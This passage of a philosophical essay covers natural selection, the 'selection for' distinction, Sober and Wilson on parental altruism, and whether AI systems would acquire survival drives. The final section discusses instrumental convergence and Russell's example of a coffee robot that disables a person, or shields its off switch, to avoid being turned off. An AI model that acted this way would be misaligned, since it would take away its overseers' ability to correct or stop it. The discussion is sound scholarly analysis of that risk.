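A trait can also be useful now without being an adaptation. The thump of the heart saves lives today because a doctor with a stethoscope can hear when something is wrong with the heart. Suppose some people had silent hearts and died more often because doctors missed their illnesses. There would then be ongoing selection for the thump, but the thump would become an adaptation for alerting doctors only if it spread for that reason. Similarly, a mutation that first appears today and saves its bearer's life is not yet an adaptation.

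Anyone who calls a trait an adaptation therefore needs evidence about what caused it to spread. Its usefulness today is evidence only if conditions have stayed much the same. If they have changed, the claim isn't weakened by the trait being useless now.

### Source laws, consequence laws and forces

Sober compared the theory of natural selection with classical physics. Physics has a separate law for each kind of force, such as gravity or electrical attraction, which gives the strength of that force in given circumstances. Sober called these source laws. Physics also has a common set of laws, including F = ma, which he called consequence laws because they describe how an object moves under whatever forces act on it.

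Sober's main example of a source law in biology is Ronald Fisher's explanation of equal sex ratios. As Sober roughly states it, if a population mates at random, a son takes as many resources to raise as a daughter, and parents either have equal numbers of each or have more daughters, then there will be selection for having equal numbers. The law specifies the circumstances that give rise to selection for a trait. It holds for any species that meets the conditions, and it supports claims about populations that never existed. The insects with an excess of daughters that Hamilton described don't contradict it, because their young mate with others hatched in the same place rather than at random.

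A consequence law describes how a population will change given the fitnesses in it, whatever their source. Sober's example is a version of Hamilton's rule for altruists and selfish individuals who interact in pairs. Altruism is more likely than not to increase when r > c/b, where c is the fitness cost to the altruist, b is the fitness benefit to the recipient, and r is the probability that an individual is an altruist if its partner is one, minus the probability if its partner is selfish. If pairs form at random, r is 0 and altruism tends to decline. If like always pairs with like, r is 1 and altruism tends to increase whenever b > c. The rule applies whether the altruists share food or give alarm calls.

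The comparison with physics suggests that selection is a force pushing a population in some direction, an idea many philosophers dislike. Walsh, Lewens and Ariew (2002) argue in *The Trials of Life* that neither selection nor drift (random change in a population's make-up) is a force. They hold that explanations in terms of selection and drift describe a population's statistical structure and do not cite the causes acting on its members.

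According to Luque, Sober denied that an organism's overall fitness causes anything, and compared it to life expectancy. Life expectancy sums up the effects of things that kill people, such as smoking or a weak heart, but doesn't itself kill anyone. Walsh and colleagues later went further and treated selection in a whole population as a statistical summary too.

Some philosophers reply that selection is a cause of change in populations. Others keep the word "force", but think selection is more like friction than gravity. The dispute is still open, but selection for a trait doesn't depend on how the dispute is settled. An organism whose heart pumps blood lives longer because of the pumping, whatever the right description of the population is. The critics give us a good reason not to picture selection as something beyond the births and deaths of individuals, with an aim of its own.

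### Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini's argument

The philosopher Jerry Fodor rejected the whole idea of selection for a trait, first in a paper called *Against Darwinism* and then in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), a book he wrote with the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini. Neither of them was a creationist, and they accepted that living things share common ancestors. Their argument concerned two traits that always occur together in a population, such as pumping and thumping. Sober reconstructs it in four steps:

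1. If there is selection for pumping and none for thumping, some claims about what would happen if the two came apart must be true. For example, silent pumping hearts would spread and noisy useless ones would not.
2. Those claims can be true only if natural selection is an agent with intentions, or if there are laws about which traits there is selection for.
3. Natural selection has no mind.
4. There are no such laws.

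They concluded that it is never true that there is selection for one of the two traits and not for the other.

A breeding example illustrates the second step. A farmer who keeps only dark sheep may be breeding for dark wool, even if every dark sheep also has thick wool. The farmer's intention determines which trait the breeding is for. Natural selection has no intentions, so Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini thought that only a law could determine which trait it selects for.

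They supported the fourth step by pointing out that the effect of a trait depends heavily on circumstances. Being large helps some animals and harms others, and both large and small animals are common. Fodor compared this to getting rich. People do it through inheritance, hard work, fraud or luck, so there is unlikely to be a general theory of how to get rich.

They denied that natural selection can distinguish a trait that causes greater reproductive success from a trait that accompanies it. They did not deny that science can tell causes from correlations. If whisky with ice makes you tipsy, you can find out which ingredient is responsible by drinking whisky without ice and then ice water without whisky. They even accepted that there is a fact about which of two correlated traits causes greater reproductive success.

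### How far Sober's reply succeeds

Sober replies that this concession defeats their argument. By definition, there is selection for pumping if pumping causes greater reproductive success. Anyone who accepts that it does has therefore accepted that there is selection for pumping, and no further step is needed to distinguish it from other traits. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini asked for a mechanism that leads from the fact about reproductive success to the fact about selection, but Sober answers that there can't be one because these are the same fact.

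Biologists can also test organisms the way the drinker tests whisky and ice. If two genes always occur together in nature, a laboratory can breed some animals with the first gene disabled, others with the second disabled, and others with both disabled. Comparing how well they survive and reproduce helps show which gene matters. The scientists who run these experiments have intentions, but the causal fact they discover existed before anyone tested for it.

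Sober rejects the claim about laws as well. There is a law of gravity even though the gravitational pull on the earth depends on the positions and masses of many bodies. A theory of selection can consist of many models, each giving conditions under which there will be selection for some trait, so it doesn't need one formula that covers every case. Sober thinks that Fisher's model, which is one of these, is a mathematical truth when stated carefully. Some philosophers would deny that it is a law, because they think a law has to be a discovery about the world. If they are right, claims about what would happen if two traits did not occur together can rest on something other than a law, and the second step of the argument fails. Otherwise, Fisher's model is a law and the fourth step fails.

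The two critics made a better point about the toy, which is that whether a sieve selects for being small or for being large depends on its user. A cook who sieves flour wants the small particles, while someone panning for gold wants the large ones. Sober agrees, and says he had stipulated that balls win by reaching the bottom. But on either choice the toy sorts by size and not by colour. In nature nobody has to stipulate what counts as winning, because selection is always for traits that improve survival and reproduction.

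Fodor later said in a recorded discussion with Sober that the book claims only that there can be no *theory* of selection for traits. Sober quotes passages that make the stronger claim.

Sober's reply succeeds against both claims. A process without a mind can favour one of two traits that always occur together, just as the toy sorts balls by size without a mind. The reply does less to help a biologist establish a particular adaptation. Disabling a gene in living mice shows what the gene does now, in a laboratory, whereas a claim about adaptation is about what it did for their ancestors. Sober grants that questions about past selection are about the past, and says, correctly, that this is irrelevant to his dispute with Fodor. Disabling a gene also removes all of its effects at once, so it can show that the gene matters without showing which effect matters. To separate the effects of a heart's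 pumping from those of its sound, one would have to muffle the sound while the heart kept pumping.

### What a frog represents when it snaps at a fly

Sober's distinction identifies a cause of reproductive success. Some philosophers have hoped to use it to explain what a creature's inner states are about as well. On teleological theories, a state in an animal's brain represents a fly if the mechanism that produces the state has the function of producing it when a fly is there. The mechanism has that function if it was selected for doing so. These theories are attractive because they explain mistakes. An animal is wrong when the mechanism produces the state and no fly is there.

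Artiga (2011), in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, examines this hope with the standard example, the leopard frog. When a small dark thing moves past at the right distance and speed, the frog shoots out its tongue and swallows whatever it catches. The frog can't tell a fly from a bee or a small dark pellet. Where its ancestors lived, enough of the small dark moving things were flies for the mechanism to spread. (Real frogs eat a good deal besides flies, but philosophers usually ignore this to keep the example simple.)

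The state in the frog's brain might mean "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing". Each of these was correlated with the state in the past, and each helps to explain why the state was useful. The choice matters because it determines when the frog is mistaken. A frog that snaps at an inedible pellet has made an error if the state means "fly", but not if it means "small dark moving thing". Philosophers call this problem the indeterminacy of content.

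Many of them tried to settle the matter by asking, as with the toy, what would have happened if the properties had not occurred together. If the dark specks had been pellets, the snapping mechanism would not have evolved. If flies had looked like red triangles, frogs would have evolved a mechanism for detecting red triangles. They concluded that the mechanism is for flies and that the state means "fly". But the same reasoning led others to conclude that the state means "food", since frogs would not have evolved to catch flies if flies had not been food.

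The philosophers Goode and Griffiths objected in 1995 that the reasoning can be taken further. If food had not increased fitness, frogs would not have evolved to catch it, so the state must mean "fitness-enhancing thing", which they considered absurd. Artiga adds that, by the same reasoning, every representation that ever evolved in any animal would mean "fitness-enhancing thing".

Goode and Griffiths thought the mistake was to treat descriptions at different levels as rivals. If a machine lets only red balls through, it would be silly to ask whether it selects for being red or for being coloured. In their view the frog's state has several contents, and each suits a different science. An ecologist can say that it represents a fly, and a neuroanatomist can say that it represents a moving dot.

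Artiga rejects this for two reasons. First, it would make what the frog represents depend on who is studying it, but the theory was meant to explain representation without relying on anyone's interests. Second, the comparison with colour fails. Anything red must be coloured, but a fly could be poisonous, and food could be large and pale. Since something can have one of these properties without another, they are not the same property described at two levels.

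Artiga's own explanation is simpler. In the toy, size caused the balls to fall and colour did not, so Sober's distinction separates the two. In the frog's history, all the candidates were causes, because the mechanism would have been useless if the dark specks had not been food or if the food had not looked like dark specks. The distinction is between causes and mere correlates, so it can't be used to choose among several causes.

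The two cases also raise different questions about what would have happened. With the toy, we change the colour of a ball and see whether it still reaches the bottom, but with the frog we have to imagine both a different fly and a different frog, one that evolved to detect red triangles. Artiga supposes that flies nourish frogs with a certain protein. If flies had lacked it, frogs might have evolved to hunt other prey that contained it. Or that prey might have been too fast or too poisonous, so that frogs kept eating flies and adapted to a diet without the protein. On this method, what a living frog represents would depend on how hard it would have been for its ancestors to catch some other animal. Artiga finds that very implausible. This is an appeal to intuition, but it is hard to see how a defender of the method could reply.

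Artiga may concede slightly too much. If moving dark pellets of nutritious paste were as nourishing to frogs as flies are, being a fly would make no difference to a frog's success, and Sober's distinction would rule out being a fly as a candidate. But being nutritious and looking like a dark speck would both still cause that success, so more than one candidate would remain.

The same problem arises whenever people infer what is in a mind from what caused its success. Sober and Wilson faced it when they asked whether parents help their children for the children's sake, and AI researchers face it with agents trained on cues that always occur together. An experimenter can find out which cue triggers the behaviour by separating them, for example by offering a frog pellets instead of flies. The frog turns out to snap at small dark moving things, but this doesn't settle what its inner state means,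 because a frog whose inner state meant "fly" would also snap at pellets if it were bad at recognising flies.

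## What kind of motive natural selection installs in a mind

Natural selection affects a mind only through the behaviour it produces. A mouse that runs from owls leaves more offspring than one that doesn't, whether it runs from fear or by reflex. If two motives lead to the same behaviour in every situation that comes up, selection won't favour either one unless the other needs more resources to build and run. This makes an animal's motives harder to infer from its evolutionary history than the function of its teeth.

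In *Adaptation and Natural Selection*, Williams argued that people who make friends and avoid enemies do better, partly because others sometimes repay their help. Helpfulness can spread this way only if repayment happens often enough, but neither the helper nor the person helped needs to be aware of it. Someone who helps a neighbour out of affection can get the same help back as someone who keeps a tally of favours.

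### Executing adaptations

The evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides (1990) made a similar point about behaviour in general in *The Past Explains the Present*. The genes an animal inherits spread because of what they did for its ancestors. Selection acts without foresight, so it could not prepare the animal for the particular world it would grow up in. They write that an organism "blindly executes the programs it inherits". Its behaviour promotes fitness today only as far as today's conditions resemble ancestral ones in the respects that those programs rely on.

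Plants and fungi live without brains. Tooby and Cosmides argue that brains evolved in other lineages only because their computations regulated the body and behaviour in ways that promoted fitness.

Tooby and Cosmides argued against biologists who treated animals as pursuing fitness in whatever circumstances they met. Robin Dunbar, for example, suggested in 1988 that the varied social behaviour within a species comes from a single underlying rule, such as rearing as many offspring as possible. Tooby and Cosmides think this view confuses two kinds of feedback. In evolution, designs that lead to more offspring become more common. In a mind, some mechanisms compare the current situation with a desired one and act to close the gap. Because the two processes look alike, people mistakenly assume that animals must have whatever goal evolution seems to aim at.

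Their main example is incest avoidance. Children of close relatives are more likely to inherit two copies of a harmful gene variant, so selection favoured avoiding relatives as mates. Our ancestors couldn't test for relatedness, but children who grew up in close contact were usually siblings. Humans seem to have a mechanism that treats close contact in the first years of life as a sign of kinship and dampens sexual interest between people who had it.

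Tooby and Cosmides report that unrelated children raised together from infancy in small groups on Israeli kibbutzim (communal settlements) later showed no sexual interest in each other. Someone pursuing fitness would have had no reason to rule out healthy, unrelated partners who lived next door. The old cue of kinship, growing up together, explains the behaviour without any present benefit, though a biologist determined to find a benefit could always suggest one, for instance that strangers are easier to deceive than people who have known you since infancy.

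The kibbutz evidence is less secure than this account implies. Shor and Simchai (2009), in *Incest Avoidance, the Incest Taboo, and Social Cohesion*, interviewed adults who had grown up this way, and their findings cast doubt on how general the aversion was. But the wider claim doesn't depend on this case. Williams's stickleback, which prefers an unnaturally red model to a real male, also follows a cue that no longer leads to reproduction.

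Tooby and Cosmides accept that animals have goals, since some of their inherited mechanisms are goal-seeking. But they are sure that none of these mechanisms has maximising fitness as its goal, and they think that probably no computational system could have that goal. More likely goals are staying warm or protecting one's infant. Researchers still have to find out which goals selection produced, and this is difficult when several goals would have led an ancestor to do the same thing.

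### Three designs for a caring parent

Human parents typically want their children to do well. In Part II of *Unto Others* (1998), Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson asked whether parents want this for the child's sake, or only because they feel bad when the child is in trouble. They compared three designs:

- An altruistic parent wants the child to do well and needs no further reason.
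- A hedonistic parent wants only pleasure and freedom from pain, but feels good when the child does well and bad when it doesn't, and so looks after the child.
- A pluralistic parent has both motives.

Philosophers call a desire "ultimate" if a person has it for its own sake and "instrumental" if it serves some other desire. (This sense of "ultimate" is unrelated to Mayr's ultimate explanations.) The hedonist wants the child to be well, but only instrumentally.

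"Altruism" also has a different meaning here than it had for Hamilton. The philosopher Stich (2006) points out in *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture* that a plant can be an altruist in the biologist's sense, because that sense concerns only effects on reproduction. A parent who loves a child can be a psychological altruist even though the care spreads the parent's own genes.

Stich thinks Sober and Wilson were wise to choose parental care, because selection almost certainly shaped it and the dispute about group selection doesn't have to be settled first. Susan Blackmore complains in her *Review of Unto Others* that parental care is the least peculiar kind of human caring and the easiest to explain. Both are right, because one clear case of an unselfish motive would refute the view that all motives are selfish but would reveal little about why people help strangers.

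Sober and Wilson applied three tests to the designs.

The first is availability, since a trait can spread only if some individuals already have it. A hedonistic mother who wants her child to be well as a means to her own comfort can already think about whether the child is well, so she needs no new ideas to want this for its own sake. Sober and Wilson therefore saw no reason to think that altruistic parents were less likely to appear than hedonistic ones.

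They also considered energetic efficiency, since energy used by an animal's brain can't go to growth or reproduction. Both designs need the same ability to notice that the child is in trouble and work out how to help. The altruist has an additional ultimate desire, while the hedonist needs additional feelings or beliefs to connect the child's welfare with the parent's own, so it isn't clear that either design uses less energy.

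That leaves reliability, where even a small difference matters because a parent who often fails to help their children risks having no grandchildren. Sober and Wilson thought a direct way of controlling behaviour is usually more reliable than an indirect one. They gave the example of a marine bacterium that has to avoid oxygen. It could detect oxygen, or it could detect which way is down, since deeper water usually holds less oxygen. If the two detectors are equally accurate, the bacterium does better with the oxygen detector, because depth doesn't perfectly predict oxygen levels.

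The condition that the detectors be equally good matters because natural selection can favor an indirect design that uses a better signal. Williams's fruit flies respond to light because it predicts humidity better than sensing humidity directly would. But the hedonistic parent doesn't have a better signal, since her distress comes from the same belief that moves the altruist, that the child is in trouble.

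### Working out the reliability of each design

Suppose, for illustration, that each link in a mind works 95% of the time, independently of the others. In the altruist, a single link leads from the belief that the child needs help to the desire to help. The hedonist needs two links, one from the belief to distress and another from distress to the desire to help. Both have to work, so the hedonist forms the desire to help about 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95).

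If a pluralistic parent has two routes from the belief to helping, each works 90% of the time, and they fail independently, then both fail together only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, and the parent helps the other 99%. Two routes can therefore be more reliable together than a single better one. Engineers fit backup systems for this reason, and Sober and Wilson pointed out that living things often have them too. They concluded that selection was more likely to have produced parents with both motives than purely hedonistic ones.

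The figure of 0.99 is only right if the failures are independent. Let q be the chance that a route fails, the same for both, and let ρ be the correlation between the two failures. The chance that both fail at once is then

q² + ρq(1 − q)

With q at 0.1, this comes to 0.01 + 0.09ρ.

| Invented design | Chance that the parent helps |
|---|---|
| One link that works 95% of the time | 0.95 |
| Two such links in a row | 0.90 |
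| Two routes at 0.90 each, independent failures | 0.99 |
| Two routes at 0.90 each, correlation of 0.5 | 0.945 |
| Two routes at 0.90 each that always fail together | 0.90 |

Once the correlation passes about 0.44, the parent with two routes is less reliable than the altruist with one good link. Some correlation is likely, because exhaustion or terror could easily weaken both a parent's sympathy and distress. Sober and Wilson allowed for this by saying that the routes must be at least somewhat independent.

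Both routes also begin with the belief that the child needs help. A parent who doesn't notice one problem in ten will help at most 90% of the time, however many motives she has.

### Stich's critique

Stich described the hedonistic design in more detail than Sober and Wilson had, and distinguished two versions. In the first, which he calls Future Pain Hedonism, the parent believes that she will feel bad later if she doesn't help. In the second, Current Pain Hedonism, the child's trouble makes her feel bad now, and she believes that helping will stop the feeling. He then divided Sober and Wilson's case for reliability into four arguments.

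One argument was that distress will not follow perfectly from the belief that a child is in trouble. Stich replies that fear, anger and disgust also depend on a link between belief and feeling. We might have had a plain desire to protect ourselves whenever we believed we were in danger, but selection produced fear instead, so an imperfect link is evidently good enough for some vital purposes. The argument also does not apply to Future Pain Hedonism, because that version requires no present distress.

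Sober and Wilson had also said that a hedonistic parent must get more pleasure from seeing a child do well than from eating chocolate ice cream, which may be tricky to engineer. But selection made us fear a tiger more than the prospect of a stubbed toe, which required similar tuning. Stich credits the philosopher Edouard Machery with pointing out that an altruistic parent has other ultimate desires too, so something has to ensure that the desire to help the child usually outweighs them.

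Stich's objection to the argument from backup systems is that backups have disadvantages. People have only one heart and one liver, and a small stroke can disable them for life. Selection will add a second motive only if the extra reliability outweighs the disadvantages, and Sober and Wilson gave no reason to think it does.

The backup argument also doesn't show that the second route would be altruistic. Stich's two versions of hedonism could back each other up in a parent who both hates hearing the child cry and expects to feel guilty later. The calculation that gave 0.99 doesn't depend on whether either route is unselfish. To argue for altruism, Sober and Wilson need a reason why an altruistic second route would work better than another selfish one, such as being more reliable or less likely to fail at the same time as the first.

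Stich takes their fourth argument more seriously. Suppose a mother gets up for a crying baby night after night and feels worse each time. If she is a hedonist, who helps only because she believes it will make her feel better, and she can learn from experience, we would expect her to help less. Stich adds that she might instead conclude that she had chosen the wrong way of helping. Still, the hedonist's care, unlike an altruist's, rests on a factual belief about her own feelings, which evidence or bad reasoning could undermine. If she loses that belief, she will stop caring for the child entirely, which is a much worse fault than an occasional lapse.

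He calls this a powerful and original argument, but thinks it fails because minds contain more than ordinary beliefs. For example, on Noam Chomsky's account of grammar, we produce sentences by following rules that we can't consciously inspect, and holding a false theory of those rules doesn't change how we talk. The psychologists Susan Carey and Elizabeth Spelke argue that infants have built-in assumptions about physical objects, which still influence adults who have learned better physics. Stich calls such states "sub-doxastic", meaning below the level of belief. They guide reasoning, but our beliefs hardly affect them.

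The link between helping and feeling better could be a state of this kind. The mother would then keep helping whatever her experience, but she would still be a hedonist, because she would want the child's welfare only as a means to her own comfort. Sober and Wilson remarked that a hedonist's care would last only if she were "trapped by an unalterable illusion". Stich answers that selection seems to produce such illusions quite often when they are useful.

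He does not conclude that parents are selfish, only that Sober and Wilson's argument leaves this open.

### Schulz's defence and the problem of escape

The philosopher Armin Schulz defended Sober and Wilson in *Sober & Wilson's evolutionary arguments for psychological altruism* (2011). He argued that some of Stich's objections rest on a confusion, that the others don't establish everything Stich wanted them to, and that the evolutionary case for altruism therefore remains compelling.

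How much to concede to Stich depends on what Sober and Wilson had to show. They called their case provisional and claimed only to have provided some evidence. The example of fear shows that selection can produce a vital system that depends on feeling, but not that a less reliable design is as likely to evolve as a more reliable one when both are available.

The objection from sub-doxastic states is harder to answer. If evolutionary considerations count against the hedonist with an ordinary belief but not against the hedonist with a fixed link, altruism gains some support, because one of its rivals looks less likely. How much support it gains depends on how easily a fixed link could have arisen in ancestral minds, and there is no obvious way to estimate that. Calling the argument "compelling" therefore seems too strong, but so does Stich's claim that the analysis provides no evidence.

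The designs also lead to different behaviour when a parent can escape the distress without helping, for example by walking out of earshot. A parent who only wants to stop feeling bad now might leave, and selection would act strongly against that. A hedonistic design could survive only if the distress continued after the parent left, or if the parent firmly expected to feel terrible afterwards. But each such correction makes the hedonist behave more like an altruist, so selection has less difference in behaviour to act on.

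In *Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?*, Batson, Duncan, Ackerman and colleagues (1981) had students watch a woman apparently receiving electric shocks and gave them the chance to take her place. The researchers told some students that she shared their values and interests, which they expected to arouse empathy, and told others that she was unlike them. Among students who could leave at once if they refused, 91% of the first group offered to take her place, against 18% of the second. Among those who would have to keep watching if they refused, 82% of the first group and 64% of the second offered.

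Students who felt little empathy mostly left when they could, as people would if they wanted only to end their own discomfort. The others stayed to help. But each of the four conditions had only eleven students, and Sober and Wilson did not think experiments of this kind had settled the matter. A hedonist can say that the empathetic students stayed because they expected to feel guilty or sad if they left.

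Stich (2013), in *Why there might not be an evolutionary explanation for psychological altruism*, later argued that it is far from clear that people have ultimate desires for the welfare of others, so looking for the evolutionary origin of such desires may be premature. This is a reasonable worry about explanations that assume altruism exists, but Sober and Wilson didn't need that assumption because they were using evolution as evidence about whether altruism exists.

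### Fixed responses and learned ones

The hedonistic parent was vulnerable because she could learn the wrong lesson. An animal with fixed responses avoids this risk but can't adjust when its circumstances change. A simple model shows when learning is worth the risk.

Let p be the chance that a fixed response is the right one for the conditions an animal meets, and r the chance that an animal that learns will get it right. Let B be the gain in fitness from getting it right, and k the cost of learning, including the energy it uses and the mistakes along the way. Selection favours learning when

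(r − p)B > k

When B is 10 units of fitness and k is 1, a learner that is right 80% of the time gains 2 units over a fixed response that is right 60% of the time and loses 1 to learning, so learning spreads. If the fixed response is right 90% of the time, selection favors it over the same learner even when k is 0.

The chances p and r depend on different kinds of change. When conditions vary from one generation to the next, p is low, because a response that suited the parents may be wrong for their young. Variation within a single lifetime lowers r, because what an animal has learned may soon stop being useful. Learning therefore does best when conditions differ between generations but stay fairly stable during one animal's life, so the common idea that a changing world favours learning holds only for change between generations.

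Dunlap and Stephens (2009), in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, tested this on fruit flies. Over 30 generations, they varied how reliable the flies' experience was and how predictable the best action was. The flies evolved to learn better under some patterns of change, while other patterns selected against better learning.

The model treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they seldom are. Suppose that one rustle in twenty comes from a predator, that running away does an animal 1 unit of harm, and that staying when there is a predator does 100. An animal that runs from every rustle suffers 1 unit of harm each time. A more discerning animal never runs without cause but recognises only three predators in four, so it suffers about 1.29 units per rustle on average, nearly all of it from the predators it misses. The nervous animal is wrong about 95%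 of rustles and still does better than the discerning one, which is wrong about 1.25% of them. Selection favours responses for their results, so it can favour a mind that raises many false alarms.

Learning also needs something unlearned to start from. Natural selection can fix an animal's goals and leave it to learn how to achieve them. A rat can learn to avoid a food that made it sick, but only because it already dislikes being sick. Similarly, a parent may learn what calms a particular baby without having learned to be bothered by its crying.

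### Reasoning about how to reach an end

An animal can also picture a result it wants and work out how to get it. Suppose a child might have any of ten problems, in any of ten places, with any of ten possible remedies available. A parent who relied on a fixed response to each combination would need a thousand responses. If the parent instead wants the child to be well, and knows something about food, wounds and weather, the parent can work out what to do even in a situation that no ancestor met.

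Reasoning is slow, however, and it takes attention that the animal may need for something else. It also depends on beliefs that may be false. It suits varied problems that leave time to think, whereas an animal with an owl overhead needs a reflex.

Schulz's second argument about helping, in *Altruism, egoism, or neither* (2016), also relies on the time and attention that decisions take. An egoist has to work out how helping would serve its own interests, so animals with other motives can often decide how to help more quickly and with less attention. The same pressure can also produce animals that help by reflex or are motivated to return favours, so Schulz did not conclude that selection always produces altruists.

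Tooby and Cosmides add that even planning depends on the evolutionary past, because an animal has to recognise what kind of situation it is in before it can plan, and they think ancestral conditions shaped the categories it uses. On their account, emotions match how the whole animal operates to situations that recurred during its evolution. Fear, for example, puts an animal that might otherwise be looking for food into a state suited to danger.

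### Why nobody evolved to want genetic success

Selection could not have given our ancestors one explicit goal, the spread of their genes, and left them to work out the rest, even though reasoning towards an end is so useful. Nobody had the idea of a gene until the nineteenth century at the earliest, and Hamilton defined inclusive fitness only in 1964. This goal fails the availability test that parental altruism passed, because a mother can notice that her child is hungry but can't see what share of her genes a cousin carries.

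A wish for many descendants, by contrast, requires only the idea of having children who have children. Tooby and Cosmides doubt that any mind could be built to pursue even the goal of having as many offspring as possible, but people have long wanted heirs, so they could probably have formed the wish itself for a good part of human history. The lack of a concept therefore can't be the whole reason this wish didn't replace our other motives.

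A person whose only aim was to have descendants would also have almost no way of learning from mistakes. They would have to guess which foods, friends and risks served that aim, and would usually die before finding out how many great-grandchildren they had. Hunger and pain give people something to learn from the same day. Someone who eats rotten meat, for example, finds out within hours that it was a mistake.

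Sober and Wilson's point about reliability applies here too, and more clearly than to the choice between altruism and hedonism. A father who wants only descendants will feed his daughter if he believes that feeding her will give him more of them, so her life depends on his belief about events decades away. A father who loves his daughter needs only to see that she is hungry. Stich would reply that selection could make the first father unable to doubt his belief. But a fixed belief that feeding his daughter is always worthwhile would have the same effect as a desire to feed her, and the wish for descendants would not make him look after her any better.

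## Whether a mind that never evolved would have survival drives

Animals avoid death because ancestors that avoided it left more descendants. An AI system has no such ancestors, and several well-known scientists have concluded that it will have no wish to survive or to dominate anyone.

### The argument from ancestry

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks that people who expect AI to overthrow its makers are projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and says that the goal must come from elsewhere. In humans it came from natural selection, a competitive process, so our reasoning comes with a desire to beat rivals and amass resources. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018), he adds that a designed system could just as easily resemble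 the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that barbecue themselves for people to eat.

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that AI systems never went through natural selection and so "did not need to evolve a survival instinct". They also pointed out that female Asian elephants are highly intelligent but live in cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies. This is decent evidence that an intelligent animal need not want to dominate others, but not that it can lack a survival drive, because elephants avoid death like every other animal.

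Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, gives a fuller version. He traces all values to a living thing's need to keep rebuilding itself or die, which is why even a bacterium turns away from poison. An AI system, by contrast, produces answers for people, while data centre staff keep it running. If its power failed, he says, it would stop and do nothing to get the power back.

Eliezer Yudkowsky had warned against the same kind of projection in 2008, in a passage quoted in the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence*. He pictured all human minds as a tiny circle on a huge map of possible minds, and wrote that the size of the map "outlaws anthropomorphism as legitimate reasoning". But he concluded that we have no more right to expect human kindness from an AI than human aggression. He thinks an AI could kill people without hating them, because it had another use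 for their atoms.

Both sides therefore agree that we shouldn't read evolved emotions into machines. The reassuring argument needs more than that. Its steps are:

1. In animals, the drives to survive, to dominate and to acquire resources are products of natural selection.
2. AI systems are not products of natural selection.
3. So AI systems will not have these drives unless someone builds them in.

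The conclusion follows only if natural selection and deliberate design are the only possible sources of such drives. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, who finds the argument largely convincing, acknowledges in *The Selfish Machine* (2025) that he had always assumed natural selection was the only way, or at least the most plausible way, to produce selfishness. He was answering the claim that AI systems will themselves evolve by natural selection, which, if true, would make the second premise false. But a machine might also acquire something like a survival drive by planning, or by learning from people who have one.

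### Instrumental convergence and the coffee robot

If intelligence is the ability to find means to a goal, as Pinker says, an intelligent system may discover that staying switched on helps it reach its goal. Few animals could have worked out that dying would prevent them from feeding their young, so they evolved fear instead. A system that can plan could try to avoid being switched off even without fear.

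Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems with very different goals would seek survival and resources for this reason. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its standard form, the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that certain things would make an agent more likely to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so many different intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists five: survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

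When LeCun posted the 2019 article on Facebook, the computer scientist Stuart Russell responded with an example about survival. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the discussion. Russell imagined a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch it off, and the robot has a button that disables the person.

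Let the coffee be worth 1 and let q be the chance that the person switches the robot off on the way. The robot's expected value is 1 − q if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button. Pressing is therefore better whenever q is above zero, even though nobody gave the robot a survival instinct or a taste for power.

LeCun replied that the robot's reason to protect itself disappears once it has delivered the coffee, so people can turn it off then. He also thought that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave safeguards out of a very powerful machine's objective, or to leave themselves no way of adding more. If safeguards failed, he said, people could attack the machine physically or build another machine to stop it. Zador doubted that pressing the button was the best plan. He argued that people might retaliate unless the robot were omnipotent, and that an omnipotent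 robot would have other options, such as putting a force field around its off switch.

These replies amount to adding a penalty, c, for pressing the button, and a suitable penalty does solve the toy problem. The robot then presses only if q is greater than c. If q is 0.01 and c is 0.05, it can expect 0.99 by leaving the person alone and only 0.95 by pressing, so it doesn't press.

But the penalty covers only what the designers thought of. A robot that loses points for disabling people but not for shielding its off switch will shield the switch if it can. Russell told Zador in reply that he was trying to avoid, among other things, a robot nobody could ever switch off.

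Pinker said that an AI clever enough to be dangerous would also be clever enough to understand what people meant. But he also insisted that being smart is different from wanting something. If so, an AI could understand exactly what its designers meant and still not want to do it.

LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped choosing content to maximise clicks some years earlier. Russell took this as proof that competent people had put the wrong objective into a powerful system, while LeCun took it as proof that people notice and correct such mistakes. Both have a point, but people can correct a mistake only if the system doesn't prevent them, and Russell's argument was about systems that would prevent them.

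LeCun also objected that essentially no AI system was autonomous, since developers trained each system in advance and it then did its task without regard to any objective. This was a reasonable description in 2019, but some current models carry out tasks by running commands on a computer, and researchers can test what these models do when somebody tries to stop them.

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who moderated, thought the dispute came down to whether people could deal with the gap between a machine's objective and human values. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, but that Russell would not. Alex Turner, an AI researcher writing as TurnTrout, argued afterwards in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* that they should instead have debated how probable it is, given what we believe about an AI's objective, that seeking power is the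 best plan or that the AI learns to seek it.

### Gallow's objection

Gallow tries to work out that probability. He first splits Bostrom's thesis into two claims, that resources or survival would be useful to an agent if it had them and that the agent will pursue them. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his aims, but he isn't trying to become one, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. Only the second claim predicts what an AI will do.

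He then imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires we know nothing about. He represents her desires by giving every possible outcome a number, and treats the numbers as independent random draws with the same average. In a one-off decision between any two options, Sia is just as likely to prefer the first as the second, even if one of them gets her more resources.

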